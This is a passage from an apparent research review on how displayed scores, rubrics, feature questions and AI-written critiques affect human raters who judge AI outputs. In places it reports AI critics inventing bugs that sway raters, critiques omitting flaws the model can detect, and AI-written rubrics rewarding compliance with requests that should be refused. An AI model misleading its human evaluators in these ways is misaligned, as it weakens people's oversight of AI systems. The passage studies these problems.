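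The best evidence for their account is a survey about the rules. After the first training experiment, people rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, although both groups followed their rule equally often. In the spaceship game, people agreed more with the regret rule (6.6 against 4.8) but followed the partial return rule more, which was easier to calculate. So at least some of them seem to have applied a rule without adopting it as their own view.

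The distinction is harder to maintain when raters compare written answers, because they often form their preferences while judging. If a "warmth" score appears beside each of the two oven answers, a rater with no settled view on friendly greetings may decide on the spot that warmth matters. It then makes little sense to say that the score changed only how the rater expressed a preference, because the rater had no preference before seeing it.

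### When the displayed number is a guess

The difference between partial return and regret matters little for most comparisons of chatbot answers, because the two give the same ranking when both answers complete the task and nothing follows. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for longer tasks, such as conversations with several turns. But the finding that people follow a number without being told to use it could apply to any comparison query, such as one where a developer displays a score from an existing reward model or from a formula that rewards thoroughness.

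A simple extension of the earlier formula shows what could go wrong. Let r be the value that raters would give an answer without help, g the displayed score, and k the weight they give to the display:

P(A over B) = σ[(r_A − r_B) + k(g_A − g_B)].

A reward model fitted to these choices learns r + k·g. If g equals r, as it effectively did in the delivery game, the display only widens all the gaps between options and makes the choices more consistent. If instead g = r + e, where e is the designer's error, the reward model learns (1 + k)r + k·e. Dividing by 1 + k, which doesn't affect the ranking, leaves r plus a fraction k/(1 + k) of the error. Raters who give the display as much weight as their own view (k = 1) pass on half of its error, and raters who give it three times as much weight (k = 3) pass on three quarters.

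In the oven example, suppose that Answer A is better by 0.4 points, but the displayed score overrates B by a full point because of its greeting and its tip. With k = 1, the learned gap is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so B ranks higher. Adding raters or randomizing the order of the answers would not correct this, because the greeting and the tip inflate the displayed score wherever they appear.

The experiments' main measure, how well raters' choices fit the intended formula, would not reveal a bad score. Choices would move toward a bad score just as they moved toward a correct one, and a developer who checked only this measure would see an improvement. The other measure, how well the van drives, depends on knowing the true point values. Raters may resist a number that looks wrong, as some translators did with false error marks, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed only correct statistics, so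 their results give no estimate of how much raters would resist.

A developer without a true reward can still measure k, for example by raising or lowering the displayed score by a point on randomly chosen queries and seeing how much raters' choices shift. The developer could then subtract the estimated influence when fitting the reward model, or stop displaying the score if the influence is large. The developer would need to warn raters in advance that some scores may be wrong, which would probably make them trust the scores less.

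## Rubrics and questions about single attributes

Raters in the delivery game saw a finished score, whereas raters using a rubric score each attribute themselves, and a formula often combines the scores. They consider every attribute on the list, including some they might otherwise have skipped. Raters choosing freely decide by feel how much each attribute matters, but a rubric uses explicit weights that somebody else may have set. Anything missing from the list tends not to affect the judgment.

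### How a rubric can reverse a verdict

Suppose a rater scores the two oven answers from 1 to 5 on three attributes.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 2 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 |
| Tone | 3 | 5 |
| Total with equal weights | 11 | 12 |
| Total with accuracy counted twice | 16 | 14 |

With the same six scores from the rater, B wins if the attributes have equal weights and A wins if accuracy counts twice. If accuracy has weight w and the other attributes have weight 1, A gets 5w + 6 and B gets 2w + 10, so A wins whenever w is above 4/3. Whoever set the weights decided this verdict, perhaps without seeing either answer. A designer can also change the weights by accident. If the rubric had separate rows for friendliness and politeness, and the rater gave each the score for tone, A would win only if w were above 2.

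Rubrics can also differ in what they list. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. One answer asked for the rate, while the other assumed 3% and calculated a total. A rubric written by people required asking for the missing rate, so the first answer won. An AI-written rubric checked the calculation under whatever rate the answer assumed, so the second won. Changing the weights wouldn't have fixed the AI-written rubric, because it gave no credit for asking.

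A good rubric can draw attention to a requirement that both answers fail to meet, which difference highlighting can't do. But the rubric's author has to think of the requirement first.

### Asking which feature mattered

A developer can try to learn the weights from raters instead of setting them in advance. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did this for the driving style of a self-driving car. People watched two simulated drives, chose one, and then said which of seven features was most responsible for their preference. The features included speed, distance to other cars and distance from the centre of the lane.

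The learning program models each person's reward for a drive as a weighted sum of the drive's features. It starts with many candidate sets of weights. After each answer, it raises the probability of the sets that make that answer likely and lowers that of the rest. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate how likely each choice between drives is. For the question about features, it is based on the assumption that people tend to name the feature whose weight, multiplied by the size of the difference between the drives on that feature, is largest.

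Suppose one drive is four units faster and the other keeps one unit further from other cars. If a rater chooses the slower drive and names distance as the reason, one unit of distance must matter more to this rater than four units of speed. For a rater who makes no mistakes, a choice alone gives the program one inequality, in which the weighted differences add up in favour of the chosen drive. Naming a feature adds six more inequalities, because that feature's weighted difference must be at least as large as each of the other six.

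In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights, the program learned the weights faster with the extra question than with choices alone, even when the simulated raters made mistakes. Basu and colleagues then had ten students answer 20 queries of each kind. When the students compared the resulting cars in ten new situations, they preferred the one trained with feature questions 74% of the time.

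This is better evidence than agreement with a list would be, because the students judged the cars' actual driving. But they had just spent part of the session thinking about the seven features, which may have influenced what they looked for. The program also chose different pairs of drives for each method, so some of the improvement may have come from the choice of pairs.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether the extra question improved the choices. In a pilot with a few people, raters who also answered feature questions chose much more reliably. If raters without the question would choose the drive they truly preferred 69% of the time on a given pair, raters with the question would do so an estimated 94% of the time. But Basu and colleagues point out that when their program was going to ask about features, it picked pairs that differed in only a few of them, and such pairs may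 be easier to compare. The students in the main study felt that the question helped them compare, rating that statement 6.3 out of 7 on average.

Raters also need a way to say that they don't know which feature mattered. In a simulation with one set of true weights, the program gave a probability of 0.6 to weights close to the true ones. Letting raters skip the question when several features mattered about equally raised that probability to 0.8.

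In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), raters chose between two mushrooms that could differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. Some raters only chose a mushroom, while others also said which mushroom had the better value for each feature. The researchers then trained a model to predict both kinds of answer, giving equal weight to errors on the mushrooms and errors on the features.

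A third group answered all of these questions and also described in words which features mattered. The program treated any feature they didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It created new training pairs by swapping one or more of the unmentioned features between the two mushrooms and keeping the rater's verdict. If a rater mentions only colour, the other five features can be swapped in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways, so one answer can become up to 32 training pairs, including the original.

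This full method needed fewer comparisons than learning from plain choices, both with simulated raters and with 36 people recruited online. The advantage was largest when few features affected the reward. In a separate test on choosing flights, the method also worked when people wrote descriptions in their own words and GPT-4 converted them into lists of relevant features.

However, the people in the mushroom study weren't reporting their own tastes. The researchers had trained them to calculate tastiness from a formula. The study shows that people can report which features matter when they already know, whereas the jam tasters often seemed not to know what drove their own preferences. When raters don't know, it is riskier to assume that the features they leave out don't matter to them. If highlighting leads a rater of the oven answers to mention only the greeting, the program would create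 extra training pairs in which accuracy makes no difference, multiplying the effect of the highlighting. Peng and colleagues also note that swapping a feature such as toxicity between two texts is much harder than swapping the colour of two mushrooms.

Raters who answered the extra questions about every feature took longer than those who only chose a mushroom, and found it harder to describe their preferences. The group that also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or difficulty. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing what matters comes more naturally than going through every feature. But this group went through every feature too, and it would be surprising if the extra writing had made the task easier. With only 12 people in each group, the difference between these two groups may well be due to chance.

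### Marking errors or choosing a winner

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of evaluating the same translations. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, or chose the better of two on a five-point scale without marking anything. For each error, they recorded a category, such as accuracy, fluency or style, and whether it was major or minor. A formula turned the marks into a score. The same three people judged each translation under all three methods.

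| | Errors marked singly | Errors marked side by side | Better one chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Consistency, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Consistency, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
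| Time per translation, relative to single marking | 100% | about 120% | about 40% |

The agreement figures use a scale on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so agreement was fairly low with every method. Consistency measures how often a rater marked the same words when the same error appeared in two translations. It says more about quality than agreement does. If a rater marks an error in one translation and overlooks the same error in the other, at least one of those decisions is wrong, and researchers can see this without an answer key. (A rater who misunderstands a word in both translations would still count as consistent.)

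Only about half of the gain in consistency can be due to seeing the two translations together. Consistency also rose for pairs that raters never saw side by side, from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese to English and from 45.6% to 63.5% for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that working side by side made raters better at noticing errors in general. Practice could also explain the rise, because the researchers collected the single marks in 2023 and the rest in 2024.

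Comparing also changed which errors raters marked. In Chinese-to-English translations, the number of major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027, while the number of style errors fell from 3,865 to 1,728. Some of this change came from raters categorizing the same error differently. But when Song and colleagues checked 50 segments from one system, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked when rating one translation at a time. So comparing doesn't always push raters toward superficial differences, although research on distinction bias suggests that it might. In English-to-German translations, the mix of errors hardly changed.

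Choosing a winner took about a third as long as marking errors side by side, and it gave the same order as both marking methods for nine of the ten pairs of translation systems. The exception was a close pair that raters often called a tie. The marks may not be worth the extra time for someone who only wants to know which system is better, but they are more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix.

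### Reliability and halo effects in education

Education researchers have long compared scoring against the criteria in a rubric with overall comparative judgment, in which teachers repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work. The psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. Yang and colleagues report in their review that both methods can produce high agreement between raters, rubrics by limiting what raters consider and comparison by making the task easier. Several studies found comparison more reliable for complex work such as essays, and less demanding for the rater.

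Validity, or whether the scores measure what they should, is harder to establish. Each method contains its own definition of good work, so using one to check the other is circular. Researchers sometimes use an outside standard, for example by checking whether comparative judgments of students' mathematics match their ordinary exam marks, but most essays have no such standard. A rubric can also miss qualities that experienced teachers recognize but find hard to list.

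Rubrics are also vulnerable to the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score for every attribute. For example, a teacher who likes an essay may score its grammar too generously. The scores then look like independent evidence, although they partly reflect the same impression. Correlated scores don't prove a halo effect, because students who organize an essay well often have good grammar too.

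An experimenter can get around this by changing something that should not affect the scores. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of how people and AI judge literary style, swapped the labels on two texts, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and one by an AI. Judgments on most criteria shifted in favour of whichever text was labelled "Human-authored". The shift was especially noticeable for word choice, voice and fit with the genre, and weaker for novelty and coherence. Under either label, the judges rated Queneau's text higher on novelty and lower on coherence than the AI's, but they rated its coherence even lower when it was labelled as AI-written.

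Adding rows to a rubric doesn't reduce a halo effect that affects every row. If a rater's liking for an answer adds half a point to each of ten scores, the average is half a point too high, just as it would be with three scores. Rows with answers that raters can check should help more. A friendly greeting could easily raise a score for "clarity", but it is less likely to change the answer to "Is the temperature within 10 °F of the correct conversion?"

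### Few tests with the same raters

Few experiments have had the same people compare the same outputs with and without a rubric, which would be the most direct way to find out what a rubric does. One by Yang and colleagues comes close, because its 51 attorneys alternated between rubric scores and direct choices from one task to the next. When the researchers pooled the judgments for each task, the ranking from direct choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.15 for the ranking from rubric scores. More raters would not necessarily have improved the rubric ranking, because everyone scoring a task used the same rubric.

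A follow-up casts doubt on how much better the direct choices were. In the original experiment, the document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one, and 12 of the attorneys judged 300 of these altered pairs. The share of choices favouring the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

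Yang and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple model. Let L be the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else. Then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437,

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. If length favoured neither document, the attorneys would have chosen the better one about 57% of the time. Rubric scores in the main experiment matched the intended order 54% of the time, so most of the advantage of choosing may have come from a preference for longer documents. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because nobody scored the altered pairs with the rubric. Length may also be a fair sign of quality in legal work, where a thorough analysis takes space, and the rewriting may have changed the weaker documents in other ways.

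The experiment also changed two things at once. Attorneys with a rubric saw one document at a time, while those making a choice saw two documents and no rubric. No attorney compared two documents with a rubric, which is how a rubric would aid a comparison query, and Yang and colleagues suggest trying this.

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), some people gave essays an overall grade and others scored them by criteria. For one essay question, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.656, so they put about 83% of pairs of essays in the same order, ignoring ties. GPT-4o's overall grades matched the criterion scores slightly better, at 0.691. Because different people used the two methods, some of the disagreement may come from differences between the people rather than the methods.

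Zhang and colleagues had the same two experienced annotators use rubrics written by people and rubrics written by Google's Gemini to judge 100 pairs from RubricBench, a collection in which the worse answer often looks more impressive. The annotators matched the established verdict 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with Gemini's. The content of a rubric can therefore have a very large effect on human verdicts. But the study had no condition without a rubric, so the AI-written rubrics may have misled the annotators or merely failed to help them.

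The AI judges in the same study did have a condition without a rubric.

| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Rubric written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 39% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 60% | 83% |

People wrote their rubrics from the question alone, so they could not have just listed the strengths of the preferred answer. The large improvement is therefore good evidence that a well-chosen list of criteria can give an AI judge useful information. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers selected pairs with misleading surface features.

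Even with a good rubric, the AI judge could still reach a bad verdict. In one case, the rubric required complete, ready-to-use code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but still chose it for its better explanation. In another case, the judge counted how many items each answer satisfied, so meeting a minor requirement could make up for missing an essential one. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking which requirements are essential and which are only desirable.

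### Rubrics for a single question

In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly wrote a separate rubric for each question, usually as a checklist for an AI judge to apply. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such checklists in tests of instruction-following, research replication and medical conversation. For HealthBench, a medical test from 2025, physicians wrote the criteria and a language model grades answers against them. Developers also use the grades as rewards in training, so a bad checklist item can cause a model to learn the wrong behaviour as well as receive the wrong grade.

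General rubrics can be nearly useless for telling two good answers apart. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts chose between long AI-written research reports, with at least three experts judging each pair. When an AI judge scored the reports against a general rubric written by people, it gave the experts' preferred report the higher score 48.8% of the time, which is about chance. With rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question, the figure was 60.8%. When GPT-5 compared the reports without any rubric, it agreed with the experts 59.9% of the time. The test set had fewer than 600 pairs, so the 0.9-point difference could easily be chance.

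Lv and colleagues then trained a smaller model to write a rubric for each question, rewarding it when the rubric led the AI judge to score the experts' preferred report higher. This raised the judge's agreement with the experts to 65.7%, while individual experts agreed with one another 71.4% of the time. Using the new rubrics to train a system that writes reports raised its score on a separate, AI-graded test from 41.8 to 49.3. Rubrics from GPT-5 raised it to 43.4.

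Lv and colleagues thus learned the attributes and their weights from overall choices, much as Basu and colleagues learned weights from drivers' answers. The experts never saw the rubrics, so the rubrics couldn't have pushed them toward particular attributes. But a model trained this way could still learn the experts' own biases. If they favoured longer reports, for example, it could learn to write rubrics that reward length.

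AI-written rubrics can also draw on expert writing. *ResearchQA* (2025) took rubric items from survey articles in 75 academic fields. In its best case, an AI judge without the rubrics agreed with human experts 12.7 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and the rubrics reduced this gap to 9.6 points.

Without such guidance, language models often put the wrong items in a rubric. In RubricBench, five methods for generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the items that people had included, and between 54% and 76% of the items they produced matched nothing on the human list. The generated rubrics were particularly weak on safety, where they sometimes rewarded the answer that complied most fully with a request that should have been refused. On safety questions, one method using Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time with its own rubrics and 91% with rubrics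 written by people.

More recent methods have improved on this only modestly. *Rubricon* (October 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.43 with human rubrics across four tests, about 9% higher than the best alternative. On pairs from RubricBench, it matched human preferences half a percentage point more often than the next-best method.

Even with a fixed list, an AI judge may interpret the items differently from a person. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that when human experts said an answer failed an item, three AI judges agreed with them 89% to 98% of the time. The AI judges were stricter than the experts overall, probably because they gave less credit to answers that partly met an item.

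Better instructions can narrow such differences. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* found that examples, added context and judging each criterion separately tended to bring AI judges' ratings closer to people's, while more complex rubrics had the opposite effect. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), however, researchers rewrote the rubric clauses on which AI judges disagreed to make them clearer, without consulting human ratings. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. The new wording may have led the judges to interpret a clause the same way, even where people understood it differently.

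## AI-written critiques of summaries and code

A critique describes the flaws in one particular output, so it can point out a mistake that a rubric, written before anyone judged the output, did not anticipate. The evidence on AI-written critiques as an aid for raters comes largely from two OpenAI studies, one on summaries and one on computer code. In both, people who had critiques reported more flaws. OpenAI also ran a few tests of a different task, choosing the better of two outputs, and found little or no benefit from AI-written critiques.

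### More flaws found in summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticize such summaries. They asked raters to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some raters worked without critiques, while others saw up to eight from the model, sorted by the model's estimate of their helpfulness, and could adopt any of them with a click.

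Raters who saw AI-written critiques listed about 50% more flaws than raters who didn't, and took hardly any longer. Roughly two thirds of the flaws they listed came from the model, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but raters also found more major and critical ones.

People who see a list of critiques may accept invalid ones. To check for this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw and record what it was. The writers later judged whether the flaws that raters reported were valid.

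| Deliberately misleading summaries | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Raters found more of the planted flaws when they had critiques, which is good evidence that the critiques gave them real information, because someone had recorded the right answers in advance. The share of valid flaws held steady, so raters weren't noticeably less careful about each complaint. But they saw many more complaints, and the longer lists imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

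The task was also fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people understand such summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one.

### Lower ratings and slightly faster comparisons

Critiques also lowered the overall ratings. On summaries written by the model, raters with critiques found a flaw in 78% of cases and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 54% and 5.6 for unaided raters. As with the machine-marked translations, the drop alone doesn't show whether ratings became more accurate. For a comparison query, critiques help only if they lower the worse output's rating by more than the better one's.

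Saunders and colleagues had first asked raters to choose between two summaries. Critiques made raters faster, but AI-written critiques improved their accuracy so little that it could have been chance. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly. The researchers dropped this design because detecting any effect took much more work.

The standard for accuracy was the verdict of five unaided people. A rater who learns from a critique about a flaw that most people overlook may disagree with the five and be counted wrong, which puts useful critiques at a disadvantage. But human-written critiques faced the same disadvantage and still helped, so the AI-written ones were probably just weaker.

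In another small test, Saunders and colleagues added quotations to the critiques and highlighted them in the text when a rater clicked. This saved raters a little under a minute and did not change the number of flaws they found. Simply highlighting the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

A model's critiques can also omit problems that the model is able to detect. Saunders and colleagues gave a model pairs of summaries, one honest and one misleading, and compared two ways of picking the honest one. The model's direct estimate of whether a summary was flawed, given without reasons, worked better than the helpfulness score of its best critique, however many critiques it had to choose from. The researchers suspect that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over serious faults.

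### Bugs found and bugs invented

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the method to code. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors knew what the bugs were, they could easily see which critiques had caught them.

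The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. In a third condition, contractors received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and edited it.

| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person editing CriticGPT's draft |
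|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of serious problems | Lowest | Higher | About the same as CriticGPT |
| Invented bugs and nitpicks | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to an unaided person's critique | – | 63% | 60% |

The percentages are based on real ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had noticed, not on inserted bugs. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that people with CriticGPT outperformed those without it 60% of the time. That figure is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the critique written with CriticGPT, not how often those critiques caught more bugs. The contractors saw a description of the known bug, which gave them something to check, but wording can also affect such preferences. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), people ranked AI-written review comments above human ones,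 possibly just because the AI's comments read more smoothly.

Adding a person to CriticGPT mainly reduced false alarms. Contractors often kept or deleted CriticGPT's draft comments but less often added their own, so a bug that CriticGPT had missed was likely to stay missed. Compared with contractors working alone, those who used CriticGPT mainly covered more of the problems in the code. McAleese and colleagues think that unaided contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and less because they lacked specialist knowledge or the bugs were hard.

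More comments catch more bugs, but they also include more false ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + m × (number of passages criticized).

Raising the setting m produces longer critiques, which leave out fewer real problems but include more invented ones. The paper doesn't establish which setting is best for raters. Finding out would require collecting a separate set of ratings at each setting and training a model on each set.

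CriticGPT also found faults in answers that a first rater had called flawless, and most of these answers weren't code. When contractors reviewed an answer with a critique that reported a problem, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The fourfold difference overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the total, the same share that second raters found without critiques. CriticGPT would still have been useful for deciding which answers to re-read.

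### How a list of faults can tilt a comparison

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report a direct test of whether critiques help people choose between two programs. They collected pairs of programs for difficult programming problems, where one program in each pair passed the automatic tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. Seeing critiques of both programs made no significant difference to their accuracy.

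The remaining bugs were probably too hard for this early critic, which wrote one critique per program, whereas the researchers had sampled many programs to find any that passed. A stronger critic might do better, but even one that finds the decisive bug can mislead a rater with its other comments.

Suppose a user asks for a Python command that removes repeated names from a list and keeps the rest in order. Answer A suggests `list(dict.fromkeys(names))`, which is correct, and explains how it works. Answer B suggests `list(set(names))`, which removes the repeats but can scramble the order. A critic makes four comments, and the rater takes points off for each.

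| Comment | Is it fair? | Points off |
|---|---|---|
| A may not keep the order | No, false in any current version of Python | 0 if the rater checks, 3 if not |
| A fails if the list contains other lists | True, but irrelevant to names and equally true of B | 0.5 |
| A's explanation is too long | A nitpick | 0.5 |
| B may not keep the order | Yes, and serious | 3 |

Suppose also that without critiques the rater would overlook B's mistake and choose A half the time. A rater who checks the first comment takes one point off A and three off B, and picks A with probability σ(2), or 88%, under the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater who believes the comment takes four points off A instead of one, and picks A with probability σ(−1), or 27%. On this pair, the critiques help only if more than about 38% of raters check.

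A rater might need several minutes with a manual to dismiss the one-line false comment, which sounds just like the true comment about B. Real critiques also mix true and false comments. In one of McAleese and colleagues' examples, CriticGPT correctly found that a program's check on file locations was insecure, but it also flagged the program for opening files only for reading, although the user had never asked to write to them. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing invented bugs, but doesn't say how often.

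The other comments on A make the comparison unfair in two more ways. The critic mentions a limitation of both answers only under A, so it no longer cancels out. Because the critic lists only faults, A's explanation can count against A but never in its favor, even if a beginner would find it useful. Longer answers also give a critic more to complain about, so if raters respond to the number of complaints, a reward model trained on their choices could learn to prefer short answers regardless of quality. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones that make RLHF worse.

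Requiring the same number of comments on each answer wouldn't solve this, because a critic that runs out of real faults will comment on something else. Saunders and colleagues' model always had to write a critique, even of a perfect summary. It wrote five critiques of one summary about the American politician Mike Pompeo, all about the misspelling "principals", including a suggestion to add an "l".

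OpenAI's later work puts more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an automatic code reviewer that can search the whole project and run programs. They want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is worth showing if it has at least a 21% chance of being correct. If the bug would waste only 6 minutes, the comment needs a 94% chance. Trębacz and colleagues accept that the AI reviewer will miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments.

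The formula would need another term for comparison queries. A comment about one answer can be true and easy to check but still mislead the rater if the other answer has the same fault and no comment mentions it. Trębacz and colleagues also argue that a checker used in training and one that advises people need different designs. Frequent false alarms are tolerable in training, but they lead people to ignore the checker.

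### Reminders, distractions and a critic's own habits

A comment can also change what a person looks for in the rest of the output. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this with 85 people, mostly professional programmers, who each reviewed one of two short programs. Each program contained two bugs of one type and one of another. Half of the reviewers saw a comment, apparently by an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers expected these reviewers to find the other matching bug more often and the third bug less often.

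The comment on the first program was about a crash when the program receives an empty value. Reviewers rarely check for this because they assume another part of the software prevents it. The comment on the second program was about a logic error, which reviewers normally look for anyway.

| | Saw a comment | Saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual bug type: found the second one | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
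| Unusual bug type: found the different bug | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Common bug type: found the second one | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Common bug type: found the different bug | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from other bugs. The evidence that comments work as reminders is much stronger than the evidence that they don't distract. Reviewers who saw a comment found the different bug less often in both programs, and 63% of the time overall, compared with 71% for the other reviewers. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 29 percentage points to a gain of about 11.

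The reminder effect could make critiques fairer when raters compare two outputs. In the Python example, a rater who reads that A fails on lists of lists may check B for the same fault and find it. But Spadini and colleagues used only correct comments. A false comment might lead people to look for more instances of a problem that doesn't exist.

AI-written reviews seem to narrow people's attention more clearly. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with and without an AI-written review. They considered most of the issues the AI review raised valid and tended to concentrate on the places it pointed to instead of searching elsewhere. This could use their time efficiently if the AI points to the most important places.

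AI-written critiques often miss kinds of problems that people raise. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared 2,000 AI-written reviews from a system in use with reviews by people. Security made up 19.1% of the human reviews' content but only 2.0% of the AI's, while "best practices" made up 30.8% of the AI's content, more than four times the human share. Developers acted on the AI's security comments about as often as on people's, so the problem was that it made so few. Training can cause such gaps. The version of CriticGPT trained only with RLHF learned to leave out many types of error that contractors had rarely inserted into the code.

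In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions. Paid raters may well be easier to sway, because they usually never see the output again, whereas developers have to maintain the code they accept.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

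A rater can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. In the Python example, someone might correctly reject B but do so because its variable name is too short, and that reasoning could fail on another pair. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most tests of aids such as critiques check only the verdict. Their five datasets contain long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language, with experts' notes on which answers are wrong and where. Experimenters can use these notes to check whether a critique led the rater to the actual mistake. On some of the tasks, experts did better than the best AI models of early 2025.

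*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler aid that suggested what to check instead of listing faults. In the study, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban. They gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received six questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

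People with this guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so participants did no better after about 16 hours of research each than if they had accepted its answers. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups became more confident in its answer after their research. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This reasoning resembles assuming that an unmarked area of a mammogram is healthy.

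The guidance may also have caused some under-reliance. When GPT-4 was right, people with guidance moved less toward its answer than people without guidance, but when GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved toward its answer equally. The poor quality of the guidance was part of the problem. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions, and 55% of those it had labelled high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

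In a preliminary experiment with 192 other people, those who could chat with a weaker model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw its arguments for both answers. The model alone scored 75%. These results come from old models and people without relevant expertise, so better critiques or better-qualified raters might do better. Still, the results make accepting the model's answer a useful baseline, since an aid that can't beat it hasn't helped people evaluate the AI's answers.

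Deference can look like successful teamwork. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the AI's answer on the rest, where it is right 70% of the time. The person scores 20 + 0.8 × 70 = 76% without ever judging whether the AI is right. If the questions were too hard for the person to know any of the answers, they would only match the AI's score. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this kind of deference partly explains a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a model outscored both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6), although harder questions may have led to longer chats.

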